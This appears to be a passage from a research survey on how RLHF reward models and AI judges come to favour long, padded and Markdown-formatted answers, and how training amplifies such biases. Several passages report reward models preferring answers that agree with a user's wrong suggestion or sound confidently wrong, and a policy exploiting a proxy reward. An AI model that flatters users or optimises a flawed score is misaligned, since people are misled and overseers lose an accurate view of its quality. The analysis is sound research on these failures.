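*Judging the Judges* includes a similar comparison with a different result. Five AI judges compared Markdown and plain-prose versions of the same content. They also compared the paper's padded pairs, which contain the same answer with and without filler. A judge's score on each test is the share of pairs in which it chose the formatted or padded version, minus the share in which it chose the other. An unbiased judge would score zero.

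| AI judge | Markdown over prose | Padded over short |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

On 30 of the Markdown pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, but the other four judges chose it much more often than the annotators did, between 73% and 97% of the time. Two annotators are very few, though, and Bharadwaj and colleagues recruited 300 participants for their test of lists. Markdown also includes headers and bold text, and people may be indifferent to those but like a list where the content calls for one.

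To find where the graders' preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the answer pairs used to train the reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained a list, the annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. The team suggests that reward models exaggerate small imbalances like this one. But some of the rise from 65.5% to 89.5% would occur even without exaggeration. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 65.5% chance of winning corresponds to a score gap of about 0.64. A reward model that gave every list exactly this bonus would have learned the annotators' rate correctly, yet it would score the list version higher in every pair that was otherwise equal.

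### Length or information

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, turn the usual defence of graders that pick longer answers, that such answers contain more, into a formula. They propose that the quality a judge sees in an answer z to an instruction x has two parts:

$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

D is desirability, the probability that the judge will accept the answer. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and tone, but not on length. H is information mass, the amount of information in the answer. Hu and colleagues measure it by conditional entropy, roughly how much the answer contains that the instruction does not already determine. Longer answers usually have more information mass.

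The experiments varied desirability and information mass separately, with GPT-4 as both writer and judge. GPT-4's ordinary answers served as the baseline, so a win rate of 50% means that a change made no difference. The first tests varied desirability and kept information mass about the same. Answers pasted three times in a row, which triples their length without adding information, won less than half the time. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost to the baseline, by a wide margin. The next tests varied information mass by asking for concise or detailed answers. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. When a prompt asked for relevance, logic and detail together, GPT-4's answers beat the baseline 70.2% of the time.

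GPT-4 marked down the tripled answers, whereas a judge that rewarded sheer length should have favored them. This is good evidence that length influences GPT-4 mainly through information. It is weaker evidence that length has no influence of its own, because a heavy penalty for repetition could easily hide a small reward for length. The formula is also hard to refute. Hu and colleagues manipulate desirability through prompts without measuring it, so whenever a long answer loses, they can attribute the loss to low desirability.

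The padded pairs in *Judging the Judges* are a harder test because the padding reads naturally. Gemini 2.5 Flash expanded each answer to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts, so extra information can't easily explain why Llama 3.3 and both Gemini models preferred the expanded versions. The paper reports the opposite bias in Claude Sonnet 4, but a score of −0.12 on 50 pairs is too close to zero to mean much. The safer conclusion is that some judges reward padding and others roughly ignore it.

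An answer can give more real information than the reader wants. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the instruction supplies a tweet and asks whether it is offensive. One answer spends well over 500 words on context, nuance and potential harm, and the other is far shorter. GPT-4 chose the long answer and people chose the short one. This is a single case, but the split into desirability and information does not justify GPT-4's choice here, because the question hardly needed the extra information that the long answer may well contain.

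### Which biases persist in current reward models

*One Bias After Another* tests five reward models for length bias using school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection. Llama 3.1 8B attempted each problem 100 times, and the test used one correct and one incorrect solution of similar length from these attempts (171 and 184 words on average). The same model then expanded the correct solution to 477 words on average. A reward model without length bias should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is short or long.

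Length affected how all five models ranked correct and incorrect solutions. The oldest, built on a small network called DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the solutions had ordinary lengths. It usually ranked the correct solution first when that solution was the long one, so its apparent skill came from favoring longer solutions. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, overcorrected and often ranked a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Part of this penalty may be deserved if the rewriting made some solutions clumsy or introduced errors.

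In the same work, the researchers sampled 64 answers to each of several hundred AlpacaEval prompts. The correlation between length and score within a prompt averaged 0.10 in absolute value across the five models. Singhal and colleagues' reward models, from 2023, had correlations of 0.55 to 0.72. The comparison is rough because the prompts and the models that wrote the answers differ, but the gap is large enough that newer reward models almost certainly depend less on length.

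The bias persists. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on the hard setting of RM-Bench, a benchmark in which the better answer has a plainer style than the worse one. The models picked the better answer 52.5% of the time on average, with averages of 84.7% for safety, 40.9% for mathematics, 32.4% for code and 26.1% for ordinary chat. All five did much worse than chance on chat, so style outweighed quality there. A test that compares answers differing only in style cannot show this.

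One of the five, a smaller model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, picked the better, plainer answer in chat only 31.5% of the time. A larger model in the series led a major reward model leaderboard in 2026, and *One Bias After Another* found that it penalises long solutions. The two results are compatible if curation trained these models to give wordy mathematics lower scores without changing how they score conversation. The difference in size may also matter.

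Liu and colleagues also built a test from 1,000 real Arena comparisons. In each, the voter chose the shorter answer over one that was at least 30% longer and had at least as much Markdown. The reward models agreed with the voters on 32.8% of these. This result is hard to interpret because of how the comparisons were selected. Each label is one person's vote, and the set leaves out all the cases in which voters chose the longer answer. A reward model that predicted the typical voter well could also score poorly on votes that went against the usual pattern.

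Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, avoid this problem by starting from pairs that people had already labelled and then working against the label. A language model adds a feature to the losing answer and removes it from the winning one. The measure is the share of a grader's correct judgements that become wrong after the change. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes a test of formatting on the same principle, in which a model dresses up wrong mathematical solutions and degrades right ones. These are some of Zhou and colleagues' results, in per cent:

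| Grader | Judgements reversed by length | Judgements reversed by formatting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0 | 12.2 |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2 (Llama 8B) | 22.2 | 46.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 8B) | 15.5 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct RM-RB2 | 38.2 | 35.2 |

The first four models in the table are AI judges and the last three are reward models. Skywork's second version is much less sensitive to formatting than the earlier one, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to more and better preference data. General accuracy is a poor guide to this kind of robustness. Skywork-Reward-V2 and the last model in the table were almost equally accurate on the unaltered pairs (83.0% and 83.1%), but added length reversed more than twice as many of the last model's correct judgements.

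Counting only the correct judgements that rewriting turns wrong exaggerates a good grader's bias, because any rewriting will flip some close calls. Across the nine features that Zhou and colleagues tested on reward models, rewriting turned 288 of Skywork-Reward-V2's correct judgements wrong and 243 of its wrong ones right, a difference that could be due to chance. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, across twelve features, the counts were 1,087 and 118, so the direction is clear. These counts are not broken down by feature, so Skywork-Reward-V2 may still have a real bias towards formatting that the totals hide.

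How the benchmark was built could also make the figures too low. Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro re-examine the altered pairs and kept only those in which its verdict still matched the human label. That left 291 of 500 pairs for length and 304 for formatting. Gemini 2.5 Pro also has the strongest preference for Markdown of the judges in *Judging the Judges*. The filter may therefore have removed sound pairs because of their formatting, leaving those in which the better answer is easiest to recognise.

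Together, these tests support the grader explanation more firmly for formatting than for length. Most graders favour formatted text when the content is the same, and even the better reward models sometimes favour a worse answer because of its formatting. Length bias now depends on the grader and the subject, and can favour either longer or shorter answers. The AI judges in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

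Reward models have biases beyond length and formatting. *One Bias After Another* reports that all five reward models it tested often favored answers that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion, even on questions they ranked correctly without the suggestion. The rate ranged from 24% to 63%. The models also preferred a confident wrong answer to a hesitant wrong one. A policy trained on such scores could become wordy, flattering and confident at once, so what looks like a single personality could come from separate rewards, as with Llama 4 Maverick.

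In the same study, every reward model's scores also correlated weakly with how typical an answer was of particular language models, compared with other models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but for individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. The researchers think reward models may learn these styles from the synthetic answers in their training data. If they are right, a style common among today's assistants could get higher scores from the reward models used to train the next ones, even if no annotator asked for it.

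## How a small bias becomes a strong habit: the mathematics of training

The preferences measured so far are mostly modest, like the annotators' 65.5% preference for answers with lists. But training on such a preference can produce a model that uses lists in nearly every answer, rather than in 65.5% of them, because reinforcement learning keeps moving probability towards higher-scoring answers until the KL penalty outweighs the gain.

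### The best policy under a biased reward

For a given reward R and penalty strength β, the training objective has exactly one best policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(R/β), and Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out in a few lines, rewrites the objective as

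$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the policy. The second subtracts a divergence that is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so the objective peaks at π*. Solving the formula for R gives DPO's implicit reward plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt.

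Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. This reading resembles the persona selection model, which treats training examples as evidence about the Assistant, but the formula concerns only answers and holds whether or not a character connects them. Korbak and colleagues also show that without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring answer.

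Suppose a starting model can answer a question in a long or a short version, and writes the long one 30% of the time. Both are equally good, but the reward model scores the long one 0.5 higher, which corresponds to a 62% preference. Z cancels when one version's probability is divided by the other's:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{long})}{\pi^*(\text{short})} = \frac{0.3}{0.7}\times \exp\!\left(\frac{0.5}{\beta}\right)$$

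| β | Odds of the long version multiply by | Long version after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 98% |

The factor of 1.65 is the odds equivalent of a 62% preference. Training multiplies the odds of the long version by this factor once when β = 1 and ten times when β = 0.1, where almost every answer becomes the long version.

The KL penalty does little to prevent this, because moving to a style that the starting model already uses 30% of the time adds little divergence. Switching entirely to the long version adds log(1/0.3), or about 1.2. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.12, while the average reward rises by 0.35. At β = 0.5 the penalty would be 0.60, which exceeds the gain in reward, so the policy would shift only partway.

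A β of 0.1 is not unusually small. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, tried values from 0.05 to 0.5 in DPO, and Lamparth and colleagues used 0.02 in a GRPO experiment. But the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so two reward models that rank every pair identically can produce different policies.

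Win rates in controlled tests therefore cannot predict how strong a habit will become. At β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.01 points for bold text, enough to win every matched pair, would raise the use of bold from 30% to only 32%.

### What the starting model contributes

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how far training changes any behaviour that an answer either shows or does not show. Their subject is agreement with users' mistakes, but the result applies equally to lists or bold text. If a fraction p of the starting model's answers has the feature, the best policy changes that fraction by

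$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where m₁ is the average of exp(R/β) over answers with the feature, and m₀ is the same average over answers without it.

Because of the factor p(1−p), training can only strengthen a habit that the starting model sometimes shows. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning therefore determine which habits the grader can strengthen. In the example with β = 0.1, a long version that began at 1% would rise to 60%, one that began at 0.1% would reach only 13%, and one that the model never wrote would stay at zero.

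Rewarding one feature also strengthens the features that tend to accompany it. Suppose 30% of the starting model's answers are long, and it uses bold text in 80% of long answers and 20% of short ones, or 38% overall. If training makes 98% of answers long, 79% will contain bold text, even if the reward model gives no credit for bold. Traits that strengthen together are therefore only weak evidence of a character, since any correlation in the starting model's answers would have the same effect.

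Training can also increase a style that scores lower on average, because exp(R/β) gives great weight to rare high scores. Suppose short versions always score 0, while long ones score −0.5 in 90% of cases and +1 in the other 10%. The reward model then scores short answers higher on average. With β = 1, the share of long answers falls from 30% to 26%, but with β = 0.25 it rises to 71%. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible.

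They also tested the theory on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For roughly 30–40% of these, reward models scored answers that agreed with the user higher on average than answers that corrected the mistake. They then sampled several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. With more samples, agreement rose on the questions where it scored higher on average and fell on the rest, as the theory predicts.

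### Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-n selection means sampling n answers and keeping the one that scores highest. It needs no training, but developers can train a model on the selected answers, as Meta did for Llama 2 according to *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). The paper includes a simple case with two equally likely outcomes, in which the higher-scoring one is selected with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ.

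In the example here, the short version wins only if all the samples are short. With eight samples, the long version wins with probability

$$1 - 0.7^8 \approx 0.94$$

The size of the bonus makes no difference. A bonus of 0.01 gives the same 94% as a bonus of 0.5, because the top score wins however narrow its lead.

That figure holds only if the answers are otherwise equal. If their scores also vary with quality, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a good short answer will often beat a mediocre long one. With a bonus of 0.5, the long version then wins about 46% of the time, which is well above the original 30% but far from a near-constant habit.

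### How far real training follows the formula

Under the KL penalty, the same variation in quality would not change the result if it is equal among long and short answers. It cancels out of the odds, so the best policy at β = 0.1 still writes long answers 98% of the time. But that policy's answers would also have quality scores ten standard deviations above the starting model's average, which no real training run reaches.

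A real training run stops before it reaches the result the formula predicts, and the formula does not predict which changes come first. Zhang and colleagues argue that length and formatting are much easier to change than content, so they may well change early. Length might then approach its predicted level while quality has barely changed.

Shapira and colleagues treat PPO as approximating the best policy when it runs nearly to convergence with a flexible enough network. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the policy has moved a set distance. Developers who stop early may therefore see much less amplification than their β suggests. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) likewise says the actual change depends on the network's capacity, the optimisation procedure and the spread of rewards.

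The two-version example also caps length, but real answers have no such cap. Suppose answer lengths follow a bell curve with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50, and the reward model adds 0.5 for every extra 100 words. The best policy then averages 225 words at β = 0.5 and 325 words at β = 0.1. A reward model trained mostly on answers of about 200 words would then be scoring many answers unlike those it learned from.

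### Why more preference data may not help

If annotators really prefer the long version 62% of the time, a larger sample only measures that preference more precisely. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited data in their analysis, and the bias remains.

More data can fail to remove a length bias even when annotators care only about content. Suppose that every complete answer in a dataset has 200 words and every incomplete one has 100. One reward model adds a point for completeness, and another adds a point for every extra 100 words. They make identical predictions for every pair in the dataset, however many pairs it has. Their scores differ only on answers that the dataset lacks, such as an incomplete answer padded to 200 words, and a policy can start writing such answers during training.

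Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions can fit the same data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, adding a constant to every score changes neither the fit nor the best policy. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that comparisons determine the best policy if people can see everything relevant, choose exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, and reveal how often they prefer each answer in every possible pair. In practice, datasets leave out the pairs that would separate length from completeness, so adding a few pairs in which a padded answer loses would help more than adding a million of the usual kind.

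Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, demonstrated the problem with simulated robots. They generated preferences from a known correct reward, so the labels contained no human bias, and trained reward models on 52,326 pairs for each of three tasks. They then trained one set of robots on the learned rewards and another on the correct ones:

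| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour movement in that direction rather than closeness to the mouth, and it gave its highest scores to a robot that carried the spoon past the mouth towards the back of the head. The test pairs could not reveal the mistake because they showed the same kinds of movement as the training pairs. In another set of robot simulations, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) found that ordinary reward models improved only marginally as the number of comparisons grew from 200 to 2,000. Language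 data are far more varied, so these failure rates are weak evidence about chatbots. Even so, high accuracy on new pairs does not guarantee that a chatbot's reward model has learned the right goal.

Length can also earn a reward because a reward model measures content quality imperfectly. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates raters who care only about content. In the simulation, a hidden factor makes good answers longer, and the reward model receives an exact measure of length but only a noisy measure of quality. It gives length a positive weight because length supplies information about quality that the noisy measure misses. More data would not remove that weight, but a better measure of content would reduce it. This fits Singhal and colleagues' finding that length dominated most on the dataset where their reward model was least accurate.

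### How GRPO makes long mistakes cheaper

An algorithm can also affect length when the grader is neutral about it. GRPO gives each answer in a group an advantage, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. The usual version then divides an answer's contribution by its number of tokens. As Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out, this division treats long and short answers unequally:

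| Answer | Advantage | Per token at 100 tokens | Per token at 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | −1 | −0.01 | −0.0025 |
| Right | +1 | +0.01 | +0.0025 |

Each token in the long wrong answer gets only a quarter of the discouragement, including the tokens where the model could have stopped but continued. Among right answers, the bias favors short ones, which get more encouragement per token. Whether it favors long or short answers overall therefore depends on how often the model is right. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that the two effects roughly balance in ordinary GRPO, so the bias often matters little.

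Liu and colleagues tested this by training a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, rewarding only correct final answers. Their corrected version of GRPO, Dr. GRPO, divides by a fixed number instead of the answer's length and no longer divides the advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. Answers grew longer under both versions while the model was improving. Under ordinary GRPO they kept growing after improvement slowed, but Dr. GRPO restrained this growth and made wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy. The algorithm therefore caused some of the growth, though some also came with better reasoning.

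*RL in Name Only?* (2025) links the effect to wrong answers more directly. A simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong answers than when it used only right ones. The effect can be small. In *R²PO* (2026), a hundred steps of GRPO lengthened wrong answers from 281 to 295 tokens and left right ones at 212. Wrong answers were already longer before training, perhaps because harder problems take more writing, so a length gap is not by itself evidence of the bias.

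PPO's published formula does not divide by length, but Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO programs they examined do. This practice predates GRPO. The early suspicion that PPO itself made answers longer therefore had some basis, though the problem was in the code rather than the formula.

The same arithmetic would apply to chat answers scored by a reward model, where an answer counts as "wrong" if it scores below the group's average. But these experiments used mathematics problems, and much of the added length is reasoning. The division also doesn't favour bullets or bold text, except that longer answers have more room for them.

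### How length enters DPO

The logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens, so DPO's implicit reward is a sum too:

$$\beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If the logarithm averages 0.01 per token, a 100-token answer has an implicit reward of 1β and a 400-token answer has one of 4β. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that DPO therefore learns too much from pairs with a longer winner and too little from pairs with a shorter one. Their argument leaves out that DPO's updates shrink as the gap between the two implicit rewards grows, so a long winner that quickly builds up a large lead soon stops influencing training.

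Lu and colleagues tested the idea on two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one with longer winners and the other with shorter winners. After DPO, a 13-billion-parameter model averaged 51.0 on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following when trained on the first set, but 40.6 when trained on the second. They then repeated the training with SamPO, a version of DPO that samples the same number of tokens from both answers. The score for the set with shorter winners rose to 49.7, so the sum over tokens had caused most of the damage. The experiment does not show that DPO favours length whatever the data, because the damage came from shorter winners. Ordinary preference data favour longer answers because their winners tend to be longer.

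SamPO also gives a rough idea of how much the algorithm contributes to longer answers. On the full dataset, DPO raised the model's average answer from 262 tokens to 372, while SamPO raised it to 339, so equalising the token counts removed about 30% of the growth. For a Llama 3 model that had already gone through preference training, DPO hardly changed the average length, which went from 421 tokens to 422.

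Park and colleagues found that the implicit reward hardly depended on length in the preference data, but that length explained 30–46% of its variation on answers the trained model wrote itself. They conclude that DPO, like a separate reward model, goes wrong when it extrapolates to answers unlike its training data. However, part of the correlation is arithmetic. A model's own answers consist of tokens that it has, on average, made more probable than the starting model did. The implicit reward adds up these increases in log probability, so it tends to grow with length even if the model has no preference for long answers.

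### Corrections and their adoption

Park and colleagues correct DPO by subtracting α points per token from the reward in the original objective. In the DPO formula, this means the longer answer starts with a higher predicted chance of winning. With α = 0.01, a winner 100 tokens longer than the loser starts at 73%, so training does less to raise the model's probability of producing it. Another correction, in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), shortened outputs by 10–40%.

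SimPO, a variant that averages over tokens instead of summing over them, can make answers too short. In Lu and colleagues' test on dialogue data, its answers averaged about 15 tokens, and one was just "Sure!".

The main alternative to Dr. GRPO is DAPO, another 2025 variant of GRPO. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token counts equally. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares DAPO with the original GRPO, and *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes both DAPO and Dr. GRPO as partial remedies.

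Published methods have adopted the correction unevenly. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* reports that GSPO, a later relative of GRPO that works with the probability of a whole answer, kept the division by length and made its effect stronger. *R²PO* still used ordinary GRPO as its baseline in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish their training code, so outsiders cannot tell whether ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini was trained with a corrected version.

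## Training experiments: how much of the improvement is length

The mathematics explains how a small preference can become a strong habit, but only training runs can reveal how much of a model's apparent improvement comes from that habit. Most later work on the question builds on experiments that Singhal and colleagues published in 2023. They took 7-billion-parameter Llama models that had gone through supervised fine-tuning and trained each one with PPO. The rewards came from the WebGPT, StackExchange and RLCD reward models described earlier. The team also tried DPO on the same preference data. These are the average answer lengths, in tokens:

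| Preference data | Before (SFT model) | After PPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 164 |
| StackExchange | 203 | 257 | 248 |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 68 |

Answers grew in all six runs. The growth on StackExchange looks modest because the team capped answers at 256 tokens, and nearly every answer there must have reached the limit. DPO added less length than PPO on all three datasets, which suggests that the algorithm affects how much answers grow. The comparison is rough because nothing ensured that the two algorithms trained the models equally hard.

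The team also trained a reward model on judgements of harmlessness. It tended to give longer answers lower scores (a correlation of about −0.3), perhaps because refusals are short and harmless. PPO with this reward model did not make answers longer, which is the clearest sign in the study that the growth in length came mainly from the graders rather than from PPO itself.

Two of the published samples illustrate what the extra words contained. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the SFT model replied in one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, it added that moving might be painful, that some people choose to lie still, and that medication could help those with certain medical conditions. Asked which of four mixtures a magnet can separate, the SFT model wrongly chose paper and plastic cups. The PPO model correctly chose iron and aluminium nails, then went through all the other options.

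### Non-length reward gain

Reward model scores rose along with length. To find out how much of the rise came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into 20-token length buckets and compared the SFT and PPO models within each bucket. The average improvement within buckets, weighted by the number of answers in each, is the non-length reward gain.

Suppose there are only two buckets, short and long:

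| Model | Short answers | Long answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 80%, reward 0 | 20%, reward 1 | 0.20 |
| PPO | 20%, reward 0.1 | 80%, reward 1.1 | 0.90 |

The total gain is 0.70. Within each bucket, the reward rose by only 0.10, which is the non-length reward gain and makes up 14% of the total. The other 0.60 comes from the shift towards long answers, because 60% of the answers moved to a bucket where the reward is one point higher.

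In the real experiments, length accounted for 98% of the gain on WebGPT, 73% on RLCD and 47% on StackExchange.

The 2% is imprecise because the two models' answers on WebGPT and StackExchange rarely had the same length, so most buckets contained few answers from one of the models. The team therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the average WebGPT answer to 120 tokens. The share of the gain not explained by length was then 15% on WebGPT, 19% on RLCD and 57% on StackExchange, so length still accounted for most of the gain on the first two datasets.

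StackExchange differs partly because its answers were already close to the length cap before PPO, so the model had little room to raise its reward by writing more. Singhal and colleagues add that features other than length may matter more for technical questions. Scores from their StackExchange reward model also correlated less strongly with length than scores from the other two.

The measure may overstate the effect of length. If a longer answer scores higher because it mentions a cause that the shorter one left out, the calculation still attributes the whole difference to length. The length share is therefore best read as a rough upper limit. It also covers only the reward model's scores, which a model can raise without writing answers that readers would prefer.

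### A reward for length alone

To test what readers might prefer, the team replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

L is a target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for StackExchange and 120 for RLCD. The score rises with length up to the target and falls beyond it. With a target of 156, an answer of 156 tokens scores 1, and answers of 78 and 234 tokens both score 0.5.

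Simulated annotators, built from GPT-4 and older OpenAI models, then compared each model's answers with the SFT model's on 500 prompts per dataset. As a further comparison, the team sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest, with no training at all. The table gives win rates against the SFT model, with average lengths in tokens in brackets:

| Method | WebGPT | StackExchange | RLCD |
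|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length formula, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 comparisons, chance can move a win rate by about four points in either direction, so this test showed no reliable difference between the reward models and the length formula.

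*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) summarizes the result as showing that length explains most of the apparent gain from RLHF in chat. But the table supports the narrower claim that whatever the reward models had learned about content made no detectable difference to the judges. On WebGPT, PPO added 18 tokens to the average answer with the length formula and 130 with the reward model, yet the win rates were about the same. If the judges had simply been rewarding length, the longer answers should have done far better.

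The length cap complicates the WebGPT comparison. Answers that average 230 tokens under a limit of 256 must often have been cut off mid-sentence, which may have lost the reward-model version some wins. In *Judging the Judges*, the two Gemini models, Claude and Llama picked a complete answer over a truncated one between 88% and 100% of the time. RLCD gives a cleaner comparison because both versions averaged just under 100 tokens. Their win rates were 63% and 64%, so the narrower claim holds there.

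The longest-of-eight results are harder to explain. On WebGPT and RLCD, these answers were longer than those from PPO with the length formula, yet they did no better than ordinary SFT answers. Training on length evidently had some effect besides making answers longer.

Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty led the model to reach the target length by describing things more fully. Padding and repetition are unlikely under the SFT model, so they incur a large penalty. Without the penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD were longer but won less often, which fits this idea.

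The formula for the best policy raises a difficulty for this explanation. Under a reward that depends only on length, two answers of equal length get the same score, so the best policy keeps their relative probabilities from the SFT model. It can change how often the model writes 120-token answers, but not how good those answers are. One possibility is that the target discouraged very long answers, since the longest of eight samples may often be the one in which the model started to ramble. Another is that a real training run, which never reaches the best policy, changed other things too. A proponent of the persona selection model could add that a reward for length gives more weight to a thorough version of the Assistant, who would also write better answers. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

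StackExchange is an exception here too, but in the opposite direction. Choosing the longest of eight answers won 57% of comparisons, almost exactly as many as PPO. Length alone was therefore enough to match PPO's win rate on the dataset where it mattered least to the reward scores. This is possible because the win rates measure what the judges liked, which can differ from what raised the reward model's score.

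These results all come from 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, and language models rather than people compared the answers. The team tested whether a larger reward model would help, but one with 13 billion parameters was only slightly more accurate, and they did not repeat the PPO experiments at that size.

### Training on biased formatting

Zhang and colleagues ran similar experiments on formatting. They used the reward models from their data-injection tests: a baseline trained without formatted examples, and versions with a small amount of added data that favoured lists, bold text or both. They ran DPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct with 59,000 prompts, using each reward model to choose the training pairs as described earlier.

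The starting model already used lists and bold text heavily, and it used more of both after training with any of the four reward models. The reward model with extra examples of bold text increased its use of bold the most. Choosing the best of several answers had a similar but weaker effect. With the reward model biased towards both formats, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%, as the number of answers to choose from grew.

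The baseline result is the most informative. That reward model was nearly neutral about lists in matched pairs, but training on its rankings still made lists more common, probably because it rewarded something that tends to accompany lists in real answers, such as length. Testing a grader on matched pairs can therefore miss some of the formatting that training with it will produce.

In a second experiment, the team started from a version of Llama 3 8B that had been through supervised fine-tuning only and almost never used bold. They compared offline DPO, iterative DPO and PPO on the same 60,000 prompts, using the reward model biased towards both formats. Offline DPO used all the prompts at once. Iterative DPO split them into three rounds, and in each round the newest model wrote the answers to be ranked.

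For comparison, the table includes two models that other teams had trained from the same starting point, with reward models that nobody had deliberately biased. It gives the percentage of answers with each format, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, and accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems:

| Model | Bold | Lists | Win rate | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.4 | 27.0 | 10.2 | 76.9 |
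| Offline DPO | 4.2 | 44.8 | 21.4 | 79.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9 | 55.6 | 33.1 | 80.5 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 28.8 | 73.6 |
| Another team's iterative DPO | 41.5 | 48.7 | 31.3 | 82.1 |
| Another team's PPO | 7.9 | 57.4 | 33.4 | 74.1 |

Offline DPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about 12, and iterative DPO by about 100. A single round of iterative DPO, on 20,000 prompts, had roughly the same effect as offline DPO on all 60,000. Adding more answers from the old model had little effect, but training on answers from the newest model increased the bias further. Each round also reset the reference model, so the KL penalty penalized only the changes since the last reset, not the total distance from the starting model.

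The model with the most bold text was trained with an ordinary reward model. Training raised the share of its answers containing bold from one in 270 to two in five, so a large effect does not require a planted bias. The other team's PPO model used far less bold but the most lists, so ordinary reward models and training methods can produce quite different styles.

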